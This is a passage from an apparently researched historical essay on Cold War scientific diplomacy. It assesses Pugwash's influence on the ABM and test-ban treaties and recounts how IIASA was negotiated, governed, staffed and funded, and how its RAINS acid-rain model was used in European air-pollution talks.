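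The explanations may also overlap. In their letter, the Soviet scientists recalled that the Americans had called missile defence not only counterproductive but futile, because simple countermeasures would defeat it. If Soviet physicists brought that argument home, Pugwash may have added to the pessimism on which the rival explanation depends. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it is at least as plausible as the idea that the theory of crisis stability persuaded Brezhnev.

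Pugwash probably had less effect on Soviet nuclear strategy as a whole. According to the historian David Holloway, Soviet planning in the 1960s moved from striking first in a crisis towards making sure the country could strike back. The president of the Soviet Academy, who had presumably talked to Pugwash scientists, argued for deterrence at an important meeting on offensive forces. But much of the pressure for the change came from the military, and such a broad shift could have had many causes.

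The Americans had to change their position too, and the scientists needed the public's help to bring that about. By von Hippel's account, Richard Nixon made a supposed gap in missile defence a campaign issue in 1967, and President Johnson gave in and launched a national system. The army then chose sites in the suburbs of big cities for interceptors with nuclear warheads, some as large as five megatons. Residents objected, Congress began listening to the system's scientific critics, and in 1972 Nixon traded the system for limits on the Soviet one. Without the residents' opposition, the United States might not have been willing to sign a treaty.

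### What one success can prove

The ABM case does not support the claim, often made by supporters of Track II diplomacy, that it produces new ideas, because the idea was American and already existed. There is also no sign that either government used Pugwash to tell the other about its missile plans, or that the meetings made officials more confident that the other side would keep its word. There is strong evidence that Soviet and American scientists came to trust one another, and this trust helped the Americans persuade their Soviet colleagues. There is weaker evidence that Pugwash helped advance a solution that both governments could accept.

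The ABM Treaty is famous partly because it happened. Working backwards from a well-known success will turn up scientists who wanted it without showing how often such meetings fail, so the treaty is weak evidence about typical dialogues. But if a few large successes account for most of the good that dialogues do, the best case is worth studying because it shows how much can be at stake. A single case can also reveal how dialogues influence governments, for instance through repeated private meetings with people whose leaders listen to them.

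Even with better records, comparing many dialogues would not easily show whether they changed what governments did. Governments tend to allow such meetings when they already want better relations, so talks and treaties can appear together without one causing the other. Researchers cannot assign some pairs of hostile countries to hold conferences and others not to.

Another objection is that it is odd to say both that there is a good case for Pugwash's influence and that the leaders may well have agreed anyway. Rough numbers make the position clearer. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance that the leaders needed the scientists' argument and, if they did, a three-in-four chance that they got it through Pugwash and its offshoots and would not have got it in time from American officials. The chance that Pugwash was decisive is then three in eight. The three in four is a guess, and a sceptic might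 put it much lower. But even a one-in-ten chance of having brought about a major arms control treaty would be remarkable for a few conferences, as long as the treaty did some good.

The treaty's direct effects were probably modest. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a shield against a full-scale attack. The accompanying limits on offensive missiles may have mattered more, but Pugwash probably had little to do with them. Some scholars doubt that American planners ever accepted equality with the Soviet Union, and think they kept looking for an advantage. But the treaty and the missile limits were the two countries' first bilateral arms control agreements, and they made later ones easier. The scientists could not have known in 1964 that missile defence would prove disappointing, so opposing it was sensible at the time.

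Most writers on this question also depend on one book, Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999). Nearly twenty years after it appeared, Kraft and colleagues still called it the only in-depth study of the Soviet Pugwash group in its international setting. Independent work in the Russian archives could strengthen or overturn the case for Pugwash's influence.

### The test ban and Vietnam

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons anywhere but underground. Millionshchikov put this treaty on his list too, and the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, whom Kraft and Sachse cite, also credits Pugwash with generating ideas behind it. But public fear of fallout was a much more visible cause. By the end of 1962 the tests had released more than 500 megatons, and people worried about radioactive strontium, especially after a survey of baby teeth in St Louis. Pugwash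 scientists had discussed the health effects of fallout from the start, which improved understanding of the danger. In his review for Evangelista and colleagues, John Krige suggested that historians look for an influence on the treaty in these discussions, though so far the link is a reasonable guess.

Underground tests continued because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least eight inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leadership refused. Von Hippel calls the 1963 treaty more an environmental measure than an arms control one because the weapons programmes moved their tests underground.

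Two decades later, scientists did much more about the inspection problem through a joint project between the Soviet Academy and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. On 6 August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev began a moratorium on Soviet nuclear tests. In May 1986 his adviser Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist, invited the Americans to check that the tests had stopped. American seismologists set up instruments 200 kilometres from the test site in Kazakhstan. A congressman held up their first recording in the House of Representatives, which voted that summer to join the Soviet moratorium. The Senate ended American testing in 1992, and a treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996. The scientists' contribution is clear without reconstructing private conversations, because they brought back data that politicians could use.

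The Vietnam War was harder for unofficial contacts to address because it had nothing to do with scientific evidence. Evangelista lists it with the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan among the disputes that could affect arms control. Still, the Study Group outlasted American involvement in the war, and Kubbig credits the scientists with acting as icebreakers during it. This suggests that the scientists could keep talking while their governments backed opposite sides in a war, but it does not show that they helped to end it.

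### What historians have added since 2018

Recent research has mostly moved away from the question of treaties. Kraft and colleagues studied Pugwash in six countries other than the two superpowers. Lodovica Clavarino, another reviewer for Evangelista and colleagues, noted that Kraft and colleagues did not fully address its effect on policy, and thought this was perhaps wise. The editors do follow the historian James Voorhees in distinguishing direct influence on a government's decisions from influence on the climate of opinion in which governments decide. They think Pugwash arguably had the indirect influence and may have had the direct kind. As evidence that politicians took it seriously, they point to the messages that heads of state sent to the opening ceremonies in the 1960s and to later praise from Henry Kissinger and Gorbachev. Such praise is easy to give, and neither it nor the messages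 are evidence that Pugwash changed a particular decision.

Historians have also better explained why governments became interested in Pugwash. Kraft and Sachse see the 1960 Moscow conference as highly significant. After it, officials in Washington and London began to regard Pugwash as useful and to send scientific advisers and defence experts to its meetings. Their attendance makes it more plausible that Pugwash influenced Western policy directly, but it also makes that influence harder to isolate, because an adviser who already helped shape policy might have pushed for the same thing without attending.

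Fabian Lüscher has described how little room Soviet participants had to manoeuvre before 1960. They risked losing their place at the conferences if they contradicted Moscow too openly, but Westerners would have no reason to believe they wanted a compromise if they only repeated the official line. His account makes the friendships that did form more impressive, and it helps explain why so few Soviet participants wrote down their conclusions.

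Better records may not be available, because many documents on nuclear policy remain classified and the Pugwash committee's own minutes are usually short lists of agenda points. Its members did much of their business in letters, telephone calls and quiet conversations on trains and planes. Kraft and Sachse also ask whether the arms control treaties of the 1960s, which Pugwash welcomed, weakened the conferences. Once governments were negotiating directly, they had less need of scientists to carry messages, but the treaties' effect on the conferences remains unclear.

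## How was IIASA designed so that both blocs would join?

President Johnson chose McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser and the head of the Ford Foundation, to explore the idea of an East–West institute. An American ambassador told the Soviets privately before the White House announced this on 15 December 1966, in the hope that they would react well. Bundy's counterpart in Moscow was Jermen Gvishiani, deputy chairman of the Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology and son-in-law of the premier, Aleksei Kosygin. The talks they began lasted almost six years.

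Bundy soon brought in other countries. According to McDonald, he did so because a prestigious institute would be easier to build if it did not consist only of Americans and Russians, and because a body with many members would be more stable. Raiffa recalled that Bundy and Gvishiani reached this conclusion together, and that Gvishiani then asked for East Germany to join. That request led to the hardest problem in the negotiations.

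### Two Germanies

In 1967 neither the United States nor West Germany recognised East Germany as a state, and West Germany opposed its full and equal participation in international institutions. The Soviet Union wanted to raise East Germany's standing, so a deal that did so would have pleased Gvishiani's superiors. In June 1966, before negotiations began, the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, persuaded Johnson to put off announcing an East–West institute because it might undercut the policy of not recognising East Germany.

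At first both sides avoided the question of how to treat the two Germanies. In August 1967 Bundy asked the White House whether he should tell the Soviets that the two could not have equal treatment, and was told to leave the matter alone for the moment. In January 1968 Gvishiani made clear to the American ambassador that he also wanted a way around the problem.

East German participation became a problem once invitations had to be sent. Sir Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser, arranged an informal meeting of experts at the University of Sussex for June 1968 and invited West Germans but no East Germans. When Gvishiani objected, Zuckerman hinted that Gvishiani could include an East German in the Soviet team, which Zuckerman had already cleared with the West German foreign ministry. Just before the meeting, Moscow cabled that, because of tension over Berlin, nobody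 from the Soviet Union, Poland or East Germany would attend. Gvishiani later told Zuckerman and the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei that East German participation had become too big an issue once people learned that a West German team would be there.

Raiffa, who attended the Sussex meeting, remembers the participants concluding that nobody would take an institute seriously without the Soviets, and going home believing the project was over. The letters McDonald consulted give a less pessimistic picture. The meeting set up a planning group under Zuckerman, and by 12 July Gvishiani was writing to Bundy to stress Soviet interest.

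At a meeting in Vienna on 8 December 1968, Bundy, Gvishiani, Peccei and Zuckerman agreed that the institute would be nongovernmental, with scientific organisations rather than states as members. The US member would be the National Academy of Sciences. According to a draft history of the institute by Brooks and McDonald (1997), this allowed West Germany to take part through the Max Planck Society and East Germany through its academy of sciences, without either government having to recognise the other. IIASA calls these bodies National Member Organisations. It says its charter still admits one professional institution from any country, provided that the institution represents the country's scholars in the relevant fields, accepts the charter and pays its dues.

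IIASA's non-governmental label was only partly accurate. Governments were going to pay for the institute and had authorised its supposedly unofficial negotiators. American money came from the National Science Foundation, a government agency, and reached IIASA through the National Academy of Sciences. A Hungarian journal article on the founding, *Új nemzetközi kutatóközpont* ("New international research centre"), nevertheless described the institute as completely independent of governments.

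But the fiction was useful beyond the German question. In Moscow it kept the Foreign Ministry largely out of the project, which gave Gvishiani more freedom to negotiate and later meant fewer bureaucratic obstacles for good Soviet scientists who wanted to go. It also let the negotiators explore compromises without committing their governments.

Some evidence suggests that the nongovernmental form was not strictly necessary. Gvishiani and his assistant Andrei Bykov reported that the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt, said after the founding that he would have supported East German participation even in an intergovernmental institute. Their account is second-hand, and the remark was easy to make by then. The two Germanies recognised each other on 21 December 1972, less than three months after the charter was signed. Brandt's government had just refused to sign any treaty about IIASA that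 East Germany would also sign, so the remark is probably a poor guide to what he would have accepted in 1970.

The arrangement had a drawback that became clearer after the founders left. Most member organisations depended on another body for their money, often a finance ministry. By 1977 IIASA had 17 members, and 34 organisations, counting the members' funders, thought they had authority over it. Finance ministries wanted to see benefits at home. Britain's Royal Society complained that the staff published too little in traditional disciplinary journals. McDonald thinks the founders gave the member organisations too little thought because they had been doing the members' work themselves, arguing for their countries' interests, finding compromises and then selling the results at home.

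Because governments had not joined IIASA by treaty, they could also stop funding it without breaking one, as the United States did in the early 1980s. For the same reason, American membership could continue without government money.

### A Soviet chairman and an American director

The negotiators met in Moscow in the summer of 1969. Raiffa says little happened until Gvishiani, Bundy and a few others went for a walk in the woods. They agreed that the institute would be in Britain, with an American Director and a Soviet chairman of the Council, the governing board of member organisations. English would be the institute's only official language. Zuckerman's written summary of the meeting described a Council, an advisory conference, the management and some scientific advisers, but left out this bargain.

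Bundy left before the bargain was carried out. Richard Nixon had become president in January, and Bundy and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought having a Democrat represent a Republican administration would embarrass it. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, took over. According to Charles Maechling, a lawyer on Handler's team, nobody told Handler about the bargain, and he would not have considered himself bound by it. Yet his team fully expected an American director and a Soviet chairman, and the understanding survived mainly because it suited both sides.

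The Soviets, who expected to chair the Council, wanted it to be fairly powerful, while the Americans, who expected to fill the post of Director, wanted the Director to have enough freedom to run a first-class research institute. Both sides had sensible arguments, but each was also arguing for its own post. An American adviser who met Gvishiani in October 1970 concluded that the Soviets wanted to keep important decisions in American and Russian hands. If he was right, the Soviets still saw the multilateral institute as mostly a two-country affair, and this caused some friction with Zuckerman, who was formally in charge of the planning.

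The negotiators made progress on dividing power between the Council and the Director in London that December, and effectively agreed on the division in Paris in October 1971. The Council could set broad policy, while the Director would run the institute. After one more dispute, the Director also gained the power to choose the staff. According to IIASA, the Council now has one representative from each member organisation and meets twice a year, and it still appoints the institute's head.

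The division of posts outlasted the Cold War. Every director up to 1997 was American except C. S. Holling, a Canadian who served from 1981 to 1984. The Soviet, later Russian, representative chaired the Council until June 1997.

Using English as the working language was Gvishiani's idea. Rennie Whitehead, who signed the charter for Canada, recalled that Gvishiani opened the first Council meeting by saying he had seen more international projects fail over language than over anything else. When the Soviet member began to speak in Russian, Gvishiani let him finish one sentence and then asked him to try English. He later interrupted the French member too, joking that if the Russians could manage it, so could he. As a Soviet chairman, Gvishiani could impose English on a Soviet colleague, which an American could hardly have done.

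### Agreeing on what to study

An early agreement excluded strategic subjects, which were the most dangerous, but left open what the institute would do. The Soviets wanted it to concentrate on methodology, the general techniques of systems analysis such as forecasting and mathematical modelling. Westerners wanted to apply the techniques to real problems, arguing that nobody could tell whether a method worked until someone had used it. Zuckerman wanted the institute to do only applied work.

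Brooks and McDonald suggest that Soviet leaders preferred research on general methods because they hoped the right methods and a big enough computer might finally make a planned economy work as its theorists had promised. Applied research, on the other hand, might have revealed too much about how Soviet projects had turned out. A study of a particular factory might be embarrassing in a way that a general technique for scheduling factories would not.

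The negotiators kept politely agreeing to balance methodology and applied work, then finding that they still disagreed. The charter did not really end the argument. As director, Raiffa dealt with it by having both a methodology group and applied projects, and the Soviets accepted a wider range of applications as they got used to the institute.

The Americans insisted that IIASA have a project on population. Gvishiani thought it a terrific topic but told Raiffa that it would cause trouble at home, where population growth was considered a capitalist problem, so IIASA avoided it. A Soviet review of the institute then complained that the programme was unbalanced because it had nothing on population. Raiffa and Gvishiani laughed about this and agreed to start a project on food and agriculture that would include population.

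Some of the disputes were between Westerners. Peccei had founded the Club of Rome, a private group that sponsored computer models of the whole world's future, and he hoped IIASA would do similar work. Zuckerman despised such models and threatened to withdraw the Royal Society from the project. As a compromise, IIASA would not build a global model but would host conferences where others presented and documented theirs. This gave the modellers an audience and let their critics examine the models.

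Even choosing a name took years. Raiffa recalls in *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation* that the Sussex meeting chose "The Center for the Study of Problems Common to Advanced Industrialized Societies". The Soviets, who had not been there, asked what an advanced society was and what made a problem common. The term "cybernetics" was popular in Eastern Europe but meant something different in the West. Raiffa, who had written a book called *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, proposed "applied systems analysis" because nobody had a fixed idea of what it meant. He calls this technique "creative obfuscation".

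The negotiators used vague wording again when the Soviets objected to the phrase "advanced societies" in the charter and the State Department threatened to hold up funds if it was removed. After about six months they settled on "modern societies". Zuckerman then had French foreign ministry lawyers check the text, and they asked what modern societies were, which added another three months. IYBSSD 2022, a website for a United Nations year of basic science, still quotes the institute's purpose as research on "problems of modern societies". Vague wording worked here because little depended on the words, but it would have been a poor way to settle who hired the staff.

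Raiffa thinks the drafting became manageable once the negotiators stopped exchanging rival proposals and had Zuckerman combine them into one text with gaps. Each side then argued for its own position on the open points, on the understanding that no point was final until all were settled. This let them trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another.

In May 1970 Gvishiani's team gave Handler a "Confidential Annex", for his eyes only, hinting that the Soviets might join only if the institute was exempt from the American embargo on computer exports to the Soviet Union. The Americans chose not to take the hint seriously, and the Soviets did not press it. The Soviets wanted Western computers, so their decision to drop the demand suggests that they had other reasons for wanting the institute as well.

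### Why Laxenburg won

The institute was supposed to be in Britain but ended up in a dilapidated palace in a village outside Vienna, a location few of the Americans had wanted. American negotiators had favoured London or Paris since 1967. In May 1969 Bundy's team sent questionnaires to scholars it hoped to recruit, and those who commented on location ranked Vienna very low. McDonald cites only four such replies, but the worry about recruitment was reasonable, because the institute would have failed at both its aims if good Western researchers would not move there.

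The Soviets were pressing for Vienna by May 1970. In the early 1970s, Britain expelled many Soviet diplomats for spying, which ended any chance London still had of hosting the institute. France, Italy and West Germany had also offered to host it, but by October 1971 only France and Austria remained as candidates, and West Germany had come to support Vienna.

France's offer was more attractive in some ways. Its site was at Fontainebleau, near Paris, where Raiffa remembers historic rooms full of tapestries. When the visitors asked whether they could put up blackboards, install computers and make a library, they were told that everything had to stay as it was. French estimates of the renovation cost kept rising, and by the end of February 1972 France had withdrawn the site. According to Raiffa, it then offered to build a new institute in Lyon or Marseille.

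Austria's government was ready to spend enough to make Laxenburg much cheaper than a French site, but the German question again proved decisive. Austria was also offering exemption from taxes and customs duties, which international organisations usually want. France could match the exemption only through a formal agreement between governments, and East Germany would have had to be a party to it. By signing alongside East Germany, the United States and West Germany would have come close to treating it as a state. Both refused, and they also argued that a treaty would contradict the idea of a nongovernmental institute.

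To get around this, the French proposed that two countries, such as Poland and Italy, sign a treaty that would also benefit the institute's other members. The Americans accepted, but the West Germans said that this would still recognise East Germany by implication. France then offered West Germany better terms in trade talks under way at the time, and, by Raiffa's account, West Germany agreed. In the summer of 1972 Raiffa expected to direct an institute in France and began studying French.

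McDonald's documents make the outcome look less close. By March 1972 Gvishiani and Handler were already near agreement on Vienna, but kept this quiet to preserve their bargaining position and give the French a chance to improve their offer. Both accounts may be right, since Raiffa saw the offers going back and forth as a member of the site committee, while the two chief negotiators may have largely made up their minds. A divided vote in London on 6 September decided in favour of Laxenburg.

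The National Academy of Sciences had meanwhile surveyed American scientists again, and this time the result was close. But many who preferred France said they would not go to Austria at all. Some of them, mainly Jewish scientists, were concerned about antisemitism there. Raiffa came to think Austria was clearly the right choice because of its symbolism and the welcome the institute received. The first recruits included well-known Westerners despite scholars' low opinion of Vienna, though others may have stayed away.

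Austria was not one of the twelve founders, though an Austrian organisation joined in 1973. As host, it supplied the building and helped Raiffa through the local bureaucracy. The apartment it had promised for the director turned out to belong to the education ministry's part of the palace. The government offered a swimming pool and tennis courts instead, but had to withdraw the offer when Austrian universities asked why they were not getting any. To make up for this, Austria paid dues for the first three years, although it was meant to be exempt.

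### How much each member paid

By 1970 the planners had agreed on a budget of $3 million a year. The United States and the Soviet Union would each pay a third, and the other members would divide the last third equally.

Under that plan, each superpower would have paid $1 million, and the other members would have split another $1 million equally. With the eight members that planners then had in mind, the other six would have paid about $167,000 each. With twelve members, the other ten would have paid $100,000 each. Adding members would therefore have lowered the non-superpowers' shares without raising the total.

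Raiffa remembers different figures. In his account, the United States offered $2 million a year and the Soviets, to general surprise, said they would match it in convertible currency. The six smaller members would pay the remaining third, about $333,000 each. When membership grew to twelve, each newcomer paid the same as each of the original six. On those numbers, the ten smaller members would have paid $3.3 million, raising total contributions to about $7.3 million and reducing the superpowers' combined share from two-thirds to about 55 per cent.

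The two versions agree on the principle and probably describe different moments. The $3 million figure comes from papers from 1970, and the budget may have grown before the founding. Raiffa's scale fits the later dues better, since the Soviet organisation's dues for 1982 were $1.92 million. He also recalls that raising contributions was very hard, because the people who had created the institute lost power and their successors cared less. Dues are therefore unlikely to have begun at $1 million and doubled, although inflation could account for some of the difference.

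Equal shares prevented either superpower from claiming to be the main owner. Among the smaller members, they had the odd result that Bulgaria paid as much as Japan. The planners considered charging according to national income or science budgets, but East Germany and Poland preferred equal shares, even though this meant paying more. East Germany insisted on paying as much as West Germany because it wanted equal status.

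IIASA now relies less on dues. According to the institute, dues supplied just under 40 per cent of its budget of nearly €26 million in 2023, and most of the rest came from contracts and grants. In the early years, the feeling was that money tied to particular projects should not exceed a quarter of the budget.

### How many votes it took

Each bloc wanted to be sure that the other could not outvote it. In 1970 the negotiators agreed on a four-fifths majority. Under the draft they discussed in Paris in October 1971, a Council decision would need both a simple majority and the support of three-quarters of the founding members.

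Twelve organisations founded the institute, so under this draft nine had to agree to a decision and any four could block it. Five founders came from the Soviet bloc (Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Poland and the Soviet Union). The other seven came from Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. The East could therefore block a proposal even if one of its members supported it, and the West could do so even if three did.

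The seven Western founders needed at least two Eastern votes to pass a measure, and the five Eastern founders needed at least four Western votes. Without the rule on founders' votes, the West could have passed any measure alone, since seven is a simple majority of twelve.

The choice of fraction mattered more when there were only eight prospective founders, three of them Eastern:

| Founders | Majority required | Votes to pass | Votes to block | Eastern founders |
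|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | four-fifths | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | three-quarters | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | three-quarters | 9 | 4 | 5 |

With eight founders and a three-quarters rule, the East could have vetoed a decision only if all three of its members voted together. The negotiators planned to balance Canada and Japan with two more Eastern European countries, which gave the East one more vote than it needed for a veto. The rule counted only founders, so countries that joined later could not weaken either bloc's veto, even if they all came from the West.

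Neither superpower could veto a decision alone under this draft. The Soviet Union needed three allies to block one, and in 1972 it could normally expect to have them. That may be why Raiffa remembers the system as majority voting with, in effect, a Soviet veto on key issues. His description also suggests that the final charter may have required the special majority only for important questions, so the 1971 voting rules indicate what the negotiators wanted but may not match the text they signed.

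The voting rules hardly mattered in practice. Raiffa knew of only one real vote, on the site. On everything else, the Council talked until everyone could accept the wording. He compares a charter to a contingency plan, which people ignore unless things go badly wrong. But the years spent on the voting rules were probably still useful, since members may find it easier to seek consensus when they know they cannot lose a vote.

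### Hiring scientists from Moscow

Western countries wanted the Director to make all appointments. Soviet and Eastern European drafts proposed national quotas and a strong say for each member organisation over recruits from its own country. The dispute was still unresolved in Paris in October 1971, but by the end of February 1972 it had narrowed to how IIASA would approve the leaders of research projects. The Soviets then gave way. McDonald attributes this partly to personalities, since Gvishiani had come to trust Raiffa.

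The charter required two-thirds of the research scholars to come from countries with member organisations, and it entitled each member to at least one scholar chosen from people it had nominated. The Soviet organisation used the nomination clause to insist that Soviet recruits come only from its own lists.

After about six months of argument, Raiffa and the Soviets settled on a procedure. Moscow would submit a long list of candidates, and Raiffa could choose from it or reject everyone, in which case Moscow could add more names. This let the Soviet authorities keep out anyone they distrusted without letting them force the institute to take somebody it thought incompetent.

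By the end of his three-year term in 1975, Raiffa was no longer choosing from a restricted list, and he and his successor, Roger Levien, began asking for particular people. Former staff could now recommend colleagues, and governments had learned that weak candidates did not last and brought home little useful knowledge. The heads of Soviet institutes still did not want to lend out their best researchers, for reasons unrelated to ideology. Levien invited institute heads to Laxenburg to show them what their own organisations could gain in contacts, invitations and travel.

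All researchers had fixed-term contracts, usually for one or two years. Raiffa doubted that good Western scientists would move to Austria permanently, and giving a Westerner a permanent job would have meant giving one to an Easterner whose ability he could not easily judge. The Soviets at first wanted a minimum of two years, but Gvishiani accepted shorter terms after several Soviet appointments went disastrously. Fixed terms also meant that researchers regularly returned home knowing scientists from the other bloc, but the institute kept losing experienced staff.

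IIASA paid everyone on one salary scale, based on pay in France, Italy and West Germany. The scale was generous by British and Eastern European standards but low by American ones. The National Academy of Sciences therefore ran a fund to top up some American salaries, and West Germany and Japan did something similar. The pay attracted Eastern Europeans, and so did the greater professional and personal freedom that came with a job in Austria.

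That freedom worried their governments. Recruiting in Czechoslovakia was difficult because officials feared that good researchers would use IIASA to defect. Several Easterners raised the possibility of defecting with Raiffa, and the institute consistently discouraged them. McDonald thinks that defections would probably have ended IIASA. He is likely right, but the policy was hard on people who might have had good reasons to leave.

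### No secrets and no censor

IIASA did no confidential research, so it had no secrets to steal. Raiffa also kept no confidential files and never locked his office. Because the Director controlled hiring, it was harder for an intelligence service to place someone on the staff than at other international bodies in Vienna, where governments had more say in appointments.

These rules reduced the problem but did not remove it. Colleagues suspected several people from both East and West of working for intelligence services. Raiffa chose to tolerate them, to the dismay of American officials. McDonald thinks the suspected Soviets and East Europeans were mostly there to watch their own countrymen. Openness protects an institute against the theft of its own secrets, but it does little against an accusation that someone is using a job there as cover. Such an accusation did serious damage in 1981.

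The Eastern members and Japan at first wanted member organisations to approve every publication before it appeared. With twelve members, some slow and some nervous, this could have held up papers for months. They gave up the demand in return for a disclaimer on each publication that the views were the authors' own. A government could then point out that it had not endorsed an awkward finding, so it no longer needed to suppress the finding.

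The disclaimer appears on McDonald's own history of the institute, and IIASA's *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2022) still state that what employees say does not necessarily represent the views of the institute or its members. The rules also forbid staff to seek or accept instructions from any government or outside authority without the Director's approval. This protects researchers who want to be independent, but no staff rule can do much for someone whose family and next job are in a country that expects obedience.

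### Getting work done

At first, suspicion between the members slowed even small payments. The Council put about $200,000 into Raiffa's bank account in Boston, but his Soviet deputy, Alexander Letov, had to countersign every cheque. Letov was often in Moscow, so a payment of $50 could take three weeks. With Bundy's help, Raiffa got a discretionary fund of $300,000 from the Ford Foundation. He spent from it without asking, then reported to the Council, which always approved the spending and refilled the fund from the regular budget.

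The solution depended on a non-government donor that trusted Raiffa. The members judged his spending afterward, rather than approving it in advance as usual. He used the fund to buy a lodge for visiting scientists and to build tennis courts on parkland that the institute might otherwise have lost. In the meantime, the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna lent office space and staff.

Raiffa went against advice and hired fairly inexperienced administrators because he thought experienced international officials would bring more bureaucracy. Researchers were working on energy, ecology and water before 1975, the year by which Zuckerman had predicted they might start.

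Raiffa had toured the members' capitals collecting suggestions for research and found no project that everybody wanted. The founders thought a small institute should have only three or four projects, but they ended up with seven or eight so that there was something for everyone. Raiffa quietly neglected some of them. He preferred long-range questions because a government was less likely to interfere in a study of energy supplies decades ahead than in one of next year's supplies. If governments interfered anyway, the institute could work on pure methodology for a while.

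The founders also had to consider whom the research was for. They distinguished universal problems, which every country has separately, such as waste disposal, from global problems, which no country can solve alone, such as the effect of human activity on the climate. Both kinds caused difficulties. Other members grew impatient if IIASA spent a lot on one country's waste, and advice on a shared river might help one country against another. Eastern Europeans hoped the institute would act as a consultant on their particular problems, and Raiffa agreed to some of this work as long as it also advanced the methods. More often, the institute described how a system behaved and left the recommendations to others, which kept it safe but at some distance from anyone who could use the results.

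IIASA's members could be cautious. In 1974 the Council refused Raiffa's proposal that people interested in the Law of the Sea negotiations spend a summer at Laxenburg with IIASA's modellers on hand to help, although it was not a research project. The institute was barely two years old, and many members saw it as an experiment in whether people from both blocs could work together at all. They did not want to risk that experiment for one summer's work.

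It is hard to know whether the Council was too careful when it turned down a summer of work on the seabed in 1974. The seabed talks mattered to many governments, and a shared model of mining costs might have been useful to all of them. But if one delegation had claimed that the model favoured its rival, the institute would have had few supporters and no record to defend itself with. In 1980 the Council set up a committee of members from East and West to consider research on international negotiation, and the committee recommended it without reservation the following June. Money was getting tight by then, and the first attempts achieved little. The Council approved a modest project on how negotiations work in 1984.

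## What research did IIASA produce, and who used it?

The Council's caution about negotiations did not last. Ten years after the Council turned down the seabed exercise, IIASA had a team building a computer model of acid rain. The United Nations body that ran Europe's air pollution talks began using the model in 1986, which is the clearest case of governments using IIASA's research. The institute's biggest project, a study of the world's energy future, took far more people and money and ended in a public dispute about whether its computer models had contributed anything.

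### Who should cut sulphur, and by how much

Power stations that burn coal and oil release sulphur dioxide, which can drift across several borders before falling as acid rain. Countries from both blocs joined a convention on cross-border air pollution in 1979. In 1985, 21 of them signed a protocol in Helsinki that required each to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount that left its territory, by at least 30 per cent by 1993. They chose the 30 per cent figure without using any model that linked emissions to damage, according to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*.

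IIASA's Regional Acidification Information and Simulation model, or RAINS, let negotiators account for differences between countries when negotiating cuts in sulphur emissions. One country's sulphur may fall mostly on sensitive lakes and another's mostly in the sea, and some countries can clean up more cheaply than others, so an equal cut for everyone, though easy to explain, wastes money. Leen Hordijk led the project from 1984 to 1987 and much later became the institute's director.

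The calculation starts with the fuel each country burns. A million tonnes of coal that is 1 per cent sulphur contains 10,000 tonnes of sulphur. If 5 per cent of this stays in the ash, the other 9,500 tonnes goes up the chimney unless the power station has equipment to catch it. The modellers repeated this calculation for each sector of each country's economy and added the sulphur from industrial processes. Nobody knew how much fuel Europe would burn in future, so the user could choose an official forecast, a scenario in which Europe burned as much natural gas as possible, or one in which it gave up nuclear power.

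The next step was to work out where the sulphur landed. RAINS used a table, drawn from a larger atmospheric model, of the share of each country's emissions that came down in each part of Europe, rather than simulating the weather itself. For each area, it multiplied each country's emissions by the share that landed there and added the results to get the total deposition. The user could then compare that total with the critical load, the most that the local soils and lakes can take without lasting harm.

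Users could also set a limit on deposition in each area, and RAINS would search for the cheapest set of national emission cuts that met all the limits.

Suppose countries A and B each emit 60,000 tonnes of sulphur a year, and a lake district needs to receive 1,200 tonnes less. A tenth of A's sulphur lands on the lakes, but only a fiftieth of B's. Cutting a tonne costs $300 in A and $200 in B. If both cut by the same percentage, each has to cut 10,000 tonnes, which keeps 1,000 tonnes of A's sulphur and 200 of B's out of the lakes and costs $5 million in total. If A alone cuts 12,000 tonnes, the lakes receive the same 1,200 tonnes less for $3.6 million. B's cuts are cheaper per tonne, but most of the sulphur they prevent would have landed elsewhere.

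The cheapest plan makes A pay for everything, which A may not accept, so a model like this isn't enough to settle a negotiation. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2019) says in its account of the convention that such modelling is meant to find a policy that is cost-effective but also allows for equity.

*Use of Scientific Inputs for Environmental Policy-Making* (1995), an article by the European Commission's research centre, confirms that negotiators used RAINS for the second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in June 1994. IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* adds that they took the institute's cost-effectiveness approach as their guiding rationale. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol set national ceilings for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds together, and governments revised it in 2012. IIASA's *Air pollution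 control for healthier environment* dates GAINS, the successor to RAINS, to 2006.

IIASA's *The RAINS Model* claims that no earlier computer model had been at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement, and that the Gothenburg protocol would have been impossible without one like it. IIASA was assessing its own work, and UNECE, which also credits the modelling with a "vital role", sponsored the talks and had reasons to speak well of them. Governments had already agreed to cut sulphur without a model in the Helsinki protocol, so RAINS probably had more effect on how they shared out later cuts than on whether they made any. That is still a substantial effect, and it is much easier to trace than Pugwash's effect on the ABM Treaty, because the negotiators used the model openly.

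The timing weakens RAINS as an example of Cold War cooperation, since governments signed the Oslo protocol after the Soviet Union had broken up. But the team built the model and brought it into the talks while Europe was still divided, and UNECE says the work increasingly brought Eastern and Western scientists together. It probably helped that both blocs belonged to the institute that produced the model. A Polish official had less reason to suspect a calculation from Laxenburg than one from the West German environment ministry.

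### The energy study and its critics

IIASA began its energy study after the 1973 oil shock, under the West German physicist Wolf Häfele. More than 140 scientists from 20 countries worked on it over seven years, at a cost of about $6.5 million. Cooperating organisations included the Siberian Power Institute, the American Electric Power Research Institute and the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World*, came out in 1981.

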